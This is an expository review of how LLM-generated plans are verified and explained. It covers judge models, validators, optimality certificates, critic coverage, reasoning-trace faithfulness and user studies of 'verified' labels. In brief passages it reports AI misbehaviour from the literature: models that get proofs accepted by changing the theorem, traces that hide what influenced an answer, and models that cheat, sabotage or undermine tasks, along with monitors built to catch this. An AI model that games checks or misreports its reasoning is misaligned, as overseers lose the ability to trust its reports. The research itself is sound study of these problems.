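Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, measured how good such judgement is. They used recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator, with many unnecessary, contradictory or missing actions. A judge model flagged errors and a second model revised the sequence, and they repeated this until the judge flagged no more errors or five rounds had passed.

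Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were real errors. On 1,408 actions that Hariharan and colleagues had annotated by hand, a single pass gave these results:

| Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Handwritten rules | 22% | 71% |

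The paper reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision with repeated rounds, but these figures come from different judges. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision, while DeepSeek-R1 had 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors. Gemini 2.5 did best overall, with 89% recall and 99% precision when it also made the revisions. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

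The handwritten rules did much worse than any model, so a conventional program isn't necessarily a better critic. Simple rules can miss most of what matters or be wrong.

For an explanation, the judge's recall on errors matters more than its precision, because the user sees the plan after the judge has stopped reporting errors. Suppose 30 of 100 plans contain one error each, and the judge has 80% recall, so it misses six. If it also approves all 70 good plans, 6 of the 76 approved plans, or 8%, are faulty. If 60 of the 100 plans had been faulty, the figure would be 12 out of 52, or 23%. The reliability of an approval therefore depends on how many of the original plans were faulty. The reliability of a correct validator's verdict does not depend on this, because each plan's validity follows from the definitions, independently of the other plans.

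A judge's approval also has no fixed meaning. One can read a validator's definition of validity, but a judge that finds no fault may or may not have checked for the upside-down glass. Hariharan and colleagues found that judges tended to miss problems that depended on distant steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. They also report that 96.5% of sequences settled within three rounds, but this figure doesn't measure how many errors remained.

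Two judges may rank planners differently on matters of taste. Shen and colleagues used both language-model judges and a model trained to predict which itinerary suits a request. The language-model judges preferred o1-mini's itineraries to the real ones in 23.2% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12.9%. The trained model reversed the order, with 12.4% for o1-mini and 22.3% for GPT-4o. Neither judge's preference is enough to support the claim "This trip suits your tastes", but the system can report which judge preferred the trip.

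### Proving "cheapest" and "impossible"

A validator can show that a plan works and add up its cost, but it doesn't compare the plan with others. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three guarantees a planner can give: the plan is correct, no other plan has a lower cost, and a task reported as unsolvable is unsolvable. Anyone can check the first by replaying the plan. The other two need a certificate that a separate program can check.

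Their certificate for "no cheaper plan" rests on a statement about the current state s and the cost c so far. One has to prove three things about it:

1. It is true at the start, when the cost is zero.
2. If it is true before an action, it is true afterwards.
3. It is false in any goal state reached for less than the claimed minimum cost.

It follows that no plan can reach the goal more cheaply. The parcel task shows how this works. Let each action cost 1, and let M(s) be the number of these facts that are true in s:

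- the parcel is in the truck or at the clinic;
- the truck is fuelled or at the clinic;
- the truck is at the clinic;
- the parcel is at the clinic.

The statement is "c ≥ M(s), and the parcel is at the clinic only if the truck is too". At the start, c and M(s) are both zero. Every action adds 1 to c and at most 1 to M(s). Unloading requires the truck to be at the clinic, and no action takes the truck away. Once the parcel reaches the clinic, all four facts are true, so c is at least 4. The plan load, refuel, drive, unload has a cost of 4, which is therefore the minimum.

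Dold and colleagues write such statements as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which an existing proof checker can verify. They also show how A*, a standard search algorithm, can produce the certificates with modest extra work. A language model could produce the plan, and a conventional planner could prove that it is optimal.

Proving that a task is impossible works similarly, except that the statement must be false in every goal state, whatever the cost. Suppose the dispatcher wants to end with the parcel at the clinic and a full tank. A suitable statement is that the truck is never in two places at once, its tank is empty whenever it is at the clinic, and the parcel is at the clinic only if the truck is. No action makes this statement false, and it rules out the goal.

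*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* notes that a plan is usually short, but a certificate that no plan exists, or that no better plan exists, can in the worst case grow exponentially with the size of the task. To handle actions that take time, the paper first translates the planning problem into another formalism, so the certificate proves the original problem unsolvable only if that translation is correct.

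In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write programs to solve any task in a given domain, along with proofs that the programs always succeed. Lean accepted the proofs for 12 of 13 domains. The guarantee covers tasks that meet conditions the user supplies. For example, in a domain where each spanner can tighten only one nut, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts. The system also checks that the model has proved the exact theorem requested, since models sometimes get a proof accepted by changing the theorem.

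### From evidence to a sentence

The table gives the strongest sentence that each kind of evidence supports, next to a tempting one that goes too far.

| Evidence | Strongest truthful sentence | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replay | "The plan works if these rules and starting facts hold." | "The plan will work." |
| Passes from several critics | "The plan passed these checks: …" | "The plan meets all your needs." |
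| Approval from a language-model judge | "A language model reviewed the plan and found no fault." | "The plan has no faults." |
| 100 clean simulated runs | "None of 100 simulated trips failed." | "The trip is safe." |
| Valid replay and optimality certificate | "No plan costs less under these rules and prices." | "This is the best plan." |
| Unsolvability certificate | "No plan reaches this goal under these rules." | "It can't be done." |
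| Loop ran out of rounds | "The system found no acceptable plan in ten rounds." | "No plan exists." |
| Completeness proof for a method | "This method solves every task that meets these conditions." | "This method always works." |
| No check | "The system has not checked this." | any claim that it is true |

"It can't be done" is too strong a claim because the dispatcher may have options the model doesn't include, such as asking the clinic to keep a can of diesel.

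### A request with five requirements

Suppose a traveller asks for three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400, with a flat to herself and a different restaurant for every meal. She also wants to ride the SkyWheel, a big wheel on the seafront, which must be open when she gets there. She sleeps badly, so she wants somewhere quiet.

The travel critics can check the budget, the type of room and the restaurants. They can't check the opening hours or the noise. If the plan passes, the pass rate is three out of three and coverage is three out of five. An explanation could read:

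> The listed prices for transport, meals and the flat total $1,312, which is within your $1,400 limit. This doesn't include admission fees. According to the listing, you will have the whole flat to yourself. No restaurant appears twice. The system has not checked whether the SkyWheel will be open when you arrive or whether the flat is quiet at night.

Each sentence about a check follows what the critic computed, including the missing admission fees. The last sentence comes from comparing the request with the list of critics. An ordinary program can make this comparison once each requirement has a label, but if a language model assigns the labels, it may overlook a requirement or match it to the wrong critic.

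The system could do more about the two gaps. If the database included opening hours, a critic for the SkyWheel would take only a few lines of code. For the noise, a language model could search the flat's reviews for complaints. If the search found none, the explanation could include that result, which would be useful but wouldn't verify that the flat is quiet.

### Can more critics close the gap?

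Low coverage may partly reflect unfinished work. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) enforces 32 constraints on travel plans, including some that TravelPlanner's 13 don't cover, such as opening hours and a ban on transport between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Critics are also getting easier to write. Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model list the kinds of critic that travel plans need, with light human supervision, and Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's code for several of them needed only small fixes.

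However, critics can only check conditions they have data on. When *ATLAS* (2025) moved TravelPlanner's tasks from a prepared database to live web search, it dropped the checks on room type and house rules because searches don't usually return that information. The critics then covered fewer of the traveller's preferences, even though those preferences hadn't changed.

Adding critics also raises the chance of rejecting a good plan. If each critic wrongly rejects 1% of good plans, and their mistakes are independent, 13 critics reject about 12% of them and 32 critics reject about 28%. Narrow checks do not necessarily add up to a broad guarantee. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitors gave guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task.

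Adding critics therefore works well for requirements that people can name and verify with data. It doesn't help with obstacles nobody has thought of, so even a system with 32 critics can't guarantee that nothing will go wrong.

### Do the caveats make explanations unreadable?

The opposite worry is that explanations that state all their assumptions will be too long to be useful. A full list for the truck would include its tyres, its brakes, the bridge, the driver's health and endless other conditions, and few dispatchers would read past the first line.

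A blanket warning such as "unless something goes wrong" is short but gives the reader almost no information. McCarthy makes a similar point about his own rule. Taken literally, "a tool works unless something prevents it" seems to mean only that the tool works unless it doesn't. The phrase becomes informative when it names a particular obstacle.

The explanation can instead be selective, but it should always mention a requirement that the user stated and no critic checked, because the user will otherwise assume that the system dealt with it. It should also include an assumption if it is fairly likely to fail, if failure would have serious consequences, and especially if the reader can do something about it. The traveller can phone to ask about the SkyWheel's hours. The dispatcher can check the tyres, but can't do much about the risk that a tree will fall. The other recorded assumptions, including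 the full domain model and starting state, can go on a separate page for anyone who needs to audit the plan.

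## Why the plan works and why the model chose it

The causal link from refuelling to driving justifies the refuelling step no matter who or what wrote the plan, so it can't show why the language model proposed that step.

To find out why the model added the refuelling step, researchers need to see what it does in other situations. They could give it the delivery task 100 times with an empty tank and 100 times with a full one. If it adds the step to 95 of the empty-tank plans and 4 of the full-tank plans, the state of the tank clearly affects its choice. If it adds the step to 95 plans in both cases, it is probably following a habit, such as starting every truck journey with a refuelling stop. In the dispatcher's case, where the tank is empty, a model of either kind would write the same plan, and the same causal link would justify it.

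### Did the critic's objection change the plan?

After round 2 of the three-round delivery run, the heat critic flagged refuelling with the parcel on board as a problem, and the next plan put refuelling first. The log records only the order of these events, so it doesn't show whether the model moved the refuelling stop because of the critic's output.

A similar claim about the system, such as "The system ran a third round because the heat critic objected," is safe, since anyone can read the controller's rule for requesting another plan. The language model has no such readable rule, and much of the gain from a planning loop often remains without any critique.

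To test the claim about the model, researchers can restore the prompt as it stood after round 2, change only the critic's message, and collect many new plans for each version. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the model receives after round 2 | New plans that refuel first |
|---|---|
| The heat critic's objection | 92 of 100 |
| An equally long objection that the driver's name is missing | 55 of 100 |
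| The original request again, with no objection | 20 of 100 |

In this example, any objection raises the share from 20% to 55%. That makes sense because there are only two valid orders, and a model will often try the other after one is rejected. The content of the heat critic's objection raises the share by another 37 percentage points. The margin of error on that difference is about 11 points with 100 plans per version, but it would be about 35 points with only 10, nearly as large as the difference.

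Even a clear result doesn't settle what happened in the dispatcher's run. Suppose each of the 100 runs with the real objection would also have had a definite outcome with the other objection, with 55 refuelling first and 45 loading first. Then at most 55 of the 92 plans that refuelled first would have done so anyway, so the content of the objection made the difference in at least 37 of them (40%). It made the difference in at most 45 (49%), because only 45 runs would otherwise have loaded first. So for any one of these 92 runs, the chance that the model refuelled first because of what the critic's message said is between 40% and 49%. The experiment supports the claim that this objection makes the model much more likely to refuel first, but not the claim that a particular plan refuelled first because of it.

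A better comparison message for the heat critic would mention the parcel and refuelling without objecting to their order, because models can evidently respond to the words in a message as well as to its meaning. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) investigates why small language models repeat a tool call that has just failed. Replacing the failed call in the prompt with a different failed call removed most of the tendency to repeat it. Some of the tendency remained, at least partly because the replacement shared most of its text with the original.

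Real experiments of this kind give different results for different models. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), models reconsidered mistakes in causal reasoning after receiving a critique. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its mistakes when the critique identified the causal error, but 34.5% when an equally detailed critique did not use causal terms. GPT-5.2 showed no clear difference between the two, and any structured critique seemed to be enough. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) compared interrupting an agent with and without a warning message. Removing the message improved the results of Qwen-3-8B in one set-up and worsened those of GLM-4.7. A test on one model therefore can't support a causal explanation of another model's behavior, or of the same model's behavior after an update.

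An easier check is whether the revision addresses the objection at all. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a model that should have declined an off-topic question about painting. After each round of feedback, it still answered and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to commissions. If a planning model reacted to the heat critic by choosing a different road, the log would still show an objection followed by a change. A program can rule out such cases by checking whether the new plan removes the fault the critic named.

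### Justifications that a validator can refute

A model's explanation can fail to justify its plan, whether or not it accurately describes why the model chose that plan. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. The model identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

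o1-preview gave reasons for some of its wrong answers. In one case, it counted a goal as achieved because the goal had been true at some point during the plan, although it was false at the end. In another, it counted block A as being on block C because A was on B and B was on C. Valmeekam and colleagues give only these two examples and don't report how often this happened, and the model is now more than two years old.

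Both excuses fail under the definition of a valid plan. The goal must be true in the final state, so it isn't enough for it to have been true earlier. "A on C" is a separate fact from "A on B" and "B on C", and no action in the plan had made it true. But a validator can't show whether the model relied on these excuses when it wrote the plan or produced them afterwards.

### Correct plans after invalid reasoning

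Reasoning models write a long passage of text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This trace is the obvious place to look for the origin of a plan. A trace is faithful if its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. A faithful trace can still be incorrect, because the reasoning it describes may be bad.

A trace written in ordinary English is hard to check even for correctness. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the step-by-step log of the search algorithm A*, so a program could check every line of the traces the models wrote.

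The researchers also trained some models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the search log of an unrelated maze. The table shows results for one type of maze, before and after further training that rewarded correct paths:

| Training traces | Correct plans | Correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Matching, after further training | 89.1% | 43.4% |
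| Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped, after further training | 98.5% | 0% |

The models with swapped traces found more correct paths, although their traces were unrelated to the maze they were solving. The traces still seem to have helped. On another type of maze, a model trained without traces solved 10.0% of problems, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on matching traces and 83.3% for one trained on swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from what the traces mean to a human reader.

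These figures make the traces look somewhat worse than they are, because a single wrong line in a very long log makes the whole trace invalid. Validity also stayed high on the other type of maze, where about 98% of correct plans still had a valid trace after further training. Small models that imitate search logs may differ from large ones that reason in English.

A correct plan doesn't show that the reasoning before it was correct. Even if the validator accepts the delivery plan, the system can't treat the reasoning trace as checked.

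### Do models disclose what influenced them?

Faithfulness is harder to test than correctness because nobody has a full record of the process inside the model. Researchers usually introduce an influence themselves and check whether it appears in the trace. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added a hint about the answer to a question. When the hint changed the model's answer, they counted the trace as faithful if the hint appeared in it.

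Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this kind of test on three small models. Some hints were open, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", and others were hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, the trace didn't mention it in at least 80% of cases, which Zaman and Srivastava describe as consistent with the earlier studies. Another language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint. It was unreliable on individual traces, finding only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, but these errors roughly cancel out in the overall rate.

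Zaman and Srivastava dispute what the result means. They argue that a trace is a short summary of an enormous computation, so an omission might make it incomplete instead of false. To test this, they sampled many traces for each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned the professor rose to about 90%. A 13% chance per trace would be enough to produce that figure if the samples were independent, so a user, who normally sees one trace, could still miss the mention most of the time. For the other two models, the 16-trace figure stayed below 50%, and extra samples hardly helped with the hidden hints.

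Their second experiment is more persuasive. They measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the trace. Let p(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = average of p(with hint, old trace) − p(no hint, old trace)

indirect effect = average of p(no hint, new trace) − p(no hint, old trace),

where the old trace comes from the plain question and the new one from the question with the hint. The indirect effect measures what happens when the model sees the new trace but no longer sees the hint. With the professor's hint, this effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the hint. So the reasoning in the trace did affect the answer, but a reader couldn't tell what had influenced the reasoning.

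The same thing could happen with a delivery request that includes a stray remark that head office likes to see parcels loaded first. The model might write in its trace that early loading saves time, without mentioning head office, and that argument might really lead it to load first. The explanation "The model loaded first to save time" would then leave out the remark that prompted the argument.

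*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard questions without planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and changes its argument to suit each.

### Evidence from newer models

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models by deleting one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative and solving school maths problems. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18% of the time. The answers of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason depended more on individual steps.

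The paper calls the low-scoring reasoning "decorative", but deleting one sentence at a time can miss steps that matter. If two sentences make the same point, each can look unnecessary when the other is still there, as can two refuelling stops in one plan. The tasks were also easy enough that a strong model may not need to write down any reasoning.

Difficulty matters because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next piece of text. For a long enough chain of reasoning, it has to write intermediate results down and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, distinguishes this need to reason in writing from a mere tendency to do so. On tasks that require written reasoning, the trace must contain some of the information the model uses,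 although nothing guarantees that people can understand it.

So a trace is probably better evidence about an 80-step plan than about the parcel delivery, which a strong model may be able to plan without writing anything first. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which casts doubt on the future of monitoring it. The paper also reports that training can make traces more informative, though it isn't yet clear how well the gains would survive further training. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a narrow test of models that carried on undermining a research task. Claude Mythos Preview's output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

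### Should an explanation include the model's reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper that users should not rely on traces at all. They accept that a trace can make sense, but argue that the usual training rewards correct answers regardless of the trace's content. Nothing therefore ensures that the trace's meaning is connected to the solution, and a plausible trace can make a wrong answer more convincing. They recommend that users check the solution itself to decide whether to trust it.

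On this view, an explanation should cite the validator and leave out the trace. It could also cite the model's tool calls and their results, which Kambhampati and colleagues treat separately because they have a meaning outside the model. If the model looked up the fuel level and the tool returned "empty", a reader can confirm both events from the log, but it would take an experiment to show that the reading led the model to add the refuelling step.

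This is convincing about the plan's validity, since a trace adds nothing to a successful replay. The evidence that traces harm users is weaker than the position paper suggests. The paper cites *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) as showing that traces make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In that study, people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers when they saw the trace and 54.2% when they saw only the answer. They accepted more correct answers with the trace, 75.0% compared with 60.4%.

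Traces may also help us understand the model, even if they prove nothing about the plan. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied helped others predict what a model would do. Korbak and colleagues point out that models that cheat or sabotage a task often write that they are doing so. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read the model's reasoning caught misbehaviour more effectively than those that saw only its actions.

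Korbak and colleagues argue that traces are worth reading but can't show that a model is safe, because harmful reasoning may never appear in the text. The same asymmetry applies to plans. If the trace contains "I'll ignore the closing time, since the goal has no place for it", somebody should check whether the PDDL is missing the deadline. But a trace that doesn't mention the deadline is no evidence that the PDDL includes it. A system can therefore search traces for assumptions and turn each one into a check, whether or not it shows the trace to the user.

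An explanation that quotes the model's reasoning should make clear whether the quote comes from the original trace or from a summary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally show users a summary instead of the trace, so text presented as "the model's reasoning" may have been written for the reader.

Many users may not need to know why the model chose a plan. A dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck needs to know whether the plan works and what would make it fail, and neither depends on how the model chose the plan. If a human colleague suggested refuelling out of habit, the dispatcher would still be right to accept the suggestion after checking the fuel gauge.

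Palod and colleagues provide some indirect support for this view. They showed five groups of 25 people difficult science and maths problems with an AI's answers. One group saw the AI's reasoning trace, and another saw an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. People rated the argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace.

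This suggests that people find a justification more satisfying but also mistake it for an account of how the choice was made. The argument's author had no access to how the first model had reached its answer. A clear causal link could similarly mislead the dispatcher into thinking that the language model had worked out the fuel requirement.

Explaining why the system chose a plan matters more when several plans are valid and it might favour one for a bad reason. Suppose a travel planner keeps booking the first suitable flat in its list, and the owners pay for their position. Every booking passes the checks on price and room type, so the justification is always true. Shuffling the list and running the planner again would show that the choice depends on position. Developers also need this explanation to predict whether a model that refuels when it doesn't need to will waste time on other routes.

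An explanation can combine the checked facts with the model's account if it keeps the two kinds of claim apart, as labels for each claim's source would do. For the delivery, it could read:

The refuelling stop gives the truck the fuel it needs to drive to the clinic. An earlier plan loaded the parcel first. The heat critic flagged that the medicine would be in the truck during refuelling, so the system requested another plan. The new plan, which refuels first, passed both checks. The model's written reasoning mentions keeping the medicine cool, but no test has shown whether this affected its choice.

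The "so" in the third sentence refers to the controller, whose rule anyone can inspect. If the developers had run the altered-critique test on the same model, the last sentence could report the result instead: "In tests, this objection raised the share of plans that refuel first from 55% to 92%." A dispatcher in a hurry could read only the first sentence.

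## How people use explanations marked as verified

Separating checked facts from the model's own account helps only if readers treat the two differently. Researchers have hardly tested whether they do when reading about plans. In two small studies, one of a system called VeriPlan and one of trust in planners, people worked with plans that a language model had written. The other evidence comes from mazes, exam questions, fact-checking and news headlines, and may not apply to plans.

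### VeriPlan and the user's rules

Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, describe a planning loop in which the user approves the rules before a program checks the plan. In one of their examples, a counsellor has to walk three relatives, one at a time, from a waiting room to a therapy room. Two of the three possible pairs can't be left alone together. The system, which uses GPT-4, works like this:

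1. The language model drafts a plan. It also extracts rules from the request and translates them into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen before, after or at the same time as something else.
2. The model translates the rules back into English. The user ticks the correct ones and can ask for new versions of the others. Only ticked rules count.
3. The user sets a slider for each rule. Breaking a strict rule makes the plan invalid, while breaking a flexible one only produces a notice.
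4. A model checker, a program that examines every state a system can reach, tests the plan against the rules.
5. The user and the language model both receive the list of broken rules. The model gets three attempts, after which the user can change the rules or sliders and start again.

Step 2 lets the user check for semantic drift, but a language model writes the English that the user sees. One of the paper's sample rules requires a robot to keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula printed beside the rule contains a stray "not", so a robot whose battery stays charged satisfies the formula without cleaning anything. A model translating that formula back into English could easily state the intended rule instead of the formula's actual meaning, and the user would then approve a rule that differs from the one being checked.

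The sliders also affect which rules the system checks. It checks each plan against a sample of the rules, and flexible rules are less likely to be in the sample. A report of no broken rules may therefore not cover every rule the user ticked.

### What twelve people reported

Lee and colleagues recruited 12 people through university mailing lists. Each worked on two of three scenarios (the therapy session, a dinner party and a weekly schedule) and tried four versions of the system in random order. They rated each version on seven-point scales. The table compares the full system with the other three versions and gives the p-value wherever the full system scored significantly higher. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were equally good.

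| Rating | Without sliders | Without rule translator | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the output | – | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Usefulness | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Satisfaction | – | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Ease of use | – | – | – |

These ratings are opinions and don't measure whether people ended up with better plans or noticed the bad ones. No version removed only the model checker, so its separate contribution is unknown. The full system beat the version without the rule translator, which still had the checker, about as clearly as it beat the language model alone. Checking a plan against rules that users can't correct may help them little.

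The interviews support this. Without the translator, five of the 12 people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their requests and they couldn't correct the mistake. One of them pointed out that every solution would need double-checking anyway, which seems sensible when the checker has the wrong rules.

Missing rules are harder to notice. Five people said seeing their request as a list of rules helped them organise a messy prompt and check that it was complete, but Lee and colleagues did not measure how many omissions users caught. Changing a rule was tedious because users had to enter all their instructions again.

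People used the reports of broken rules to decide what to try next, and ten also wanted the system to suggest fixes. Six used the sliders to try to focus the model on rules it kept breaking, making those stricter and relaxing the ones it already followed. Relaxing a rule made the system less likely to check it, which these users probably didn't intend. Four people said they weren't sure what the percentages did.

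### Does it help to be able to check?

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Half of GPT-4o's plans were wrong. People judged 76% of the plans correctly without an explanation and 88% with one that named the failed precondition or unmet goal. Their trust in the planner did not change significantly.

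This result may only show that people judge plans better when they are told the answer. Each verifier-grounded explanation included a verdict on whether the plan was correct, and people read it before deciding. When the same people judged plans without explanations, they decided before learning the verdict. Even with the verdict, they got 12% of the plans wrong.

Evidence about the reasons themselves comes from other tasks. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, showing the AI's answer and its confidence without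 an explanation also produced the benefit. Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were known, so the pattern may be somewhat overstated.

In their view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI found its answer. Causal links fit this view because they give a reader something to check but don't show why the language model chose a step.

Solving a maze is similar to planning. Finding the way out is hard, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses any walls is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. The AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. The study measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that people accepted.

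A highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in the smaller ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people compare the effort of checking with what they could gain.

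If plans work the same way, an explanation of the four-step delivery may add little, because the dispatcher can check the plan without help. An explanation could help more with an 80-step plan, but a long list of causal links resembles the written directions more than the highlighted path.

Every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with a path that visibly went through a wall, but in a planning loop the validator has already discarded plans with faults of that kind. The remaining errors are in the starting facts, the goal or something nobody modelled, so a dispatcher who carefully follows every causal link may find nothing wrong. Checking the depot's log or comparing the goal with the original request would be more useful.

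Later experiments also favour giving people the source material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife. On average, 30% were wrong. People who saw three relevant paragraphs were about as accurate as those who saw the whole article, and faster. A language model's explanation also saved time, but people who read one missed more errors. The researchers had prompted the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, but it explained why some of the wrong answers were wrong instead of justifying them.

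The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes a fact-checking study with more encouraging results. In that study, explanations did not increase overreliance, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every chatbot, although most people were satisfied with the answers. Because evidence can't help people who don't look at it, an explanation should state the most doubtful fact in the text, with its source and time, instead of putting it behind a link.

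Including reasons for doubt in an explanation may help people reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 58.0% of wrong answers after reading an argument for the answer, but 46.9% after reading arguments for and against it. Each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Do marks change how people read the rest?

Suppose an explanation marks the claims about fuel as checked and leaves the claim about closing time unmarked. The dispatcher might be more suspicious of the unmarked claim, or assume that someone has checked the whole explanation.

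The best-known evidence on partial labelling comes from research on news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. In their second experiment, 1,568 people decided which headlines they would consider sharing on social media. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and a third saw those labels as well as "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

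| Labels | Unlabelled false headlines that people would share | People who thought unlabelled headlines had been verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | – |
| "FALSE" only | 36.2% | 38.3% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" | 26.9% | 16.0% |

The people who trusted unlabelled headlines more were not being foolish. If a share t of all headlines is true and a share c of the false ones gets a warning, the share of true headlines among those without a warning is

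t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c)).

In this experiment, t was 0.5 and c was 0.75, which gives 80%. The absence of a warning was evidence that a headline was true, but it also made people trust the unchecked false headlines more. Once the true headlines had labels too, only half of the unlabelled ones were true, and the extra trust disappeared. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that had no label.

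If a system shows only warnings about a plan, such as a list of rules it failed to prove, the dispatcher may make the same inference and assume that everything else passed. Marking the checked claims too, and labelling the rest as unchecked, should remove that ambiguity.

Pennycook and colleagues did not test a system that shows only "checked" marks, but by their reasoning, such marks shouldn't make an unmarked claim more believable. However, people sometimes apply a label to claims it doesn't cover. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that identified AI-generated images in news posts. The labels concerned only the images, but people used them to judge whether the posts' claims were true, and believed true claims less when the image had a label. A mark on a claim about fuel could similarly affect what a dispatcher believes about closing time, though here the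 worry is that the dispatcher will believe the unmarked claim too readily.

Two studies from 2026 looked at verification marks placed on AI output or made by AI. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students used AI-written study materials labelled "expert-verified". They trusted the label because they knew the checker from their tutorials, and the paper cautions that an unknown checker might not inspire the same trust. Few dispatchers will be as familiar with VAL. The paper also warns that a label can stay in use after careful checking has stopped, and recommends recording what was checked, by whom and when.

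The other study, *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), gave 22 people an automatic checker for articles based on data. The checker identified only 12 of 29 misleading claims, while the participants identified 15. It marked most of the claims it missed as verified. Across 79 claims, it returned "unverifiable" only once, and not for the claim that the researchers considered unverifiable. A checker that almost never returns "unverifiable" will mark many claims it cannot check as verified.

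None of these results shows whether marking some claims about a plan as verified makes people believe the unmarked ones.

### A study that would test the central claim

An experiment could test whether verifier-grounded explanations help people judge plans better than narration does. Participants could play the dispatcher and accept or reject 12 delivery plans, with a bonus for each correct decision. Four plans would be sound, and four would have a fault that the verifier checks for, such as driving with an empty tank. The last four would have a fault that it doesn't check for, such as arriving after the clinic closes when the formal goal has no deadline.

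Everyone would see the same requests and plans, and could open a folder with the depot's log and the clinic's hours. Only the explanations would differ between four groups:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Narration | the language model's own reasons for the plan |
| Grounded | facts from the validation record, without marks |
| Marked | the same facts, each with a "checked" mark |
| Marked with gaps | the same again, plus a list of requirements that no critic checked |

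The explanations should be similar in length and tone, and none should include an overall verdict, to avoid the problem in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. For the truck with an empty tank, the grounded text might read, "Driving needs fuel. The tank is empty at the start, and no earlier step fills it." For the late delivery, every grounded statement would be true, but none would mention closing time. The list of gaps would have to appear with sound plans too, or its presence would reveal that a plan was flawed.

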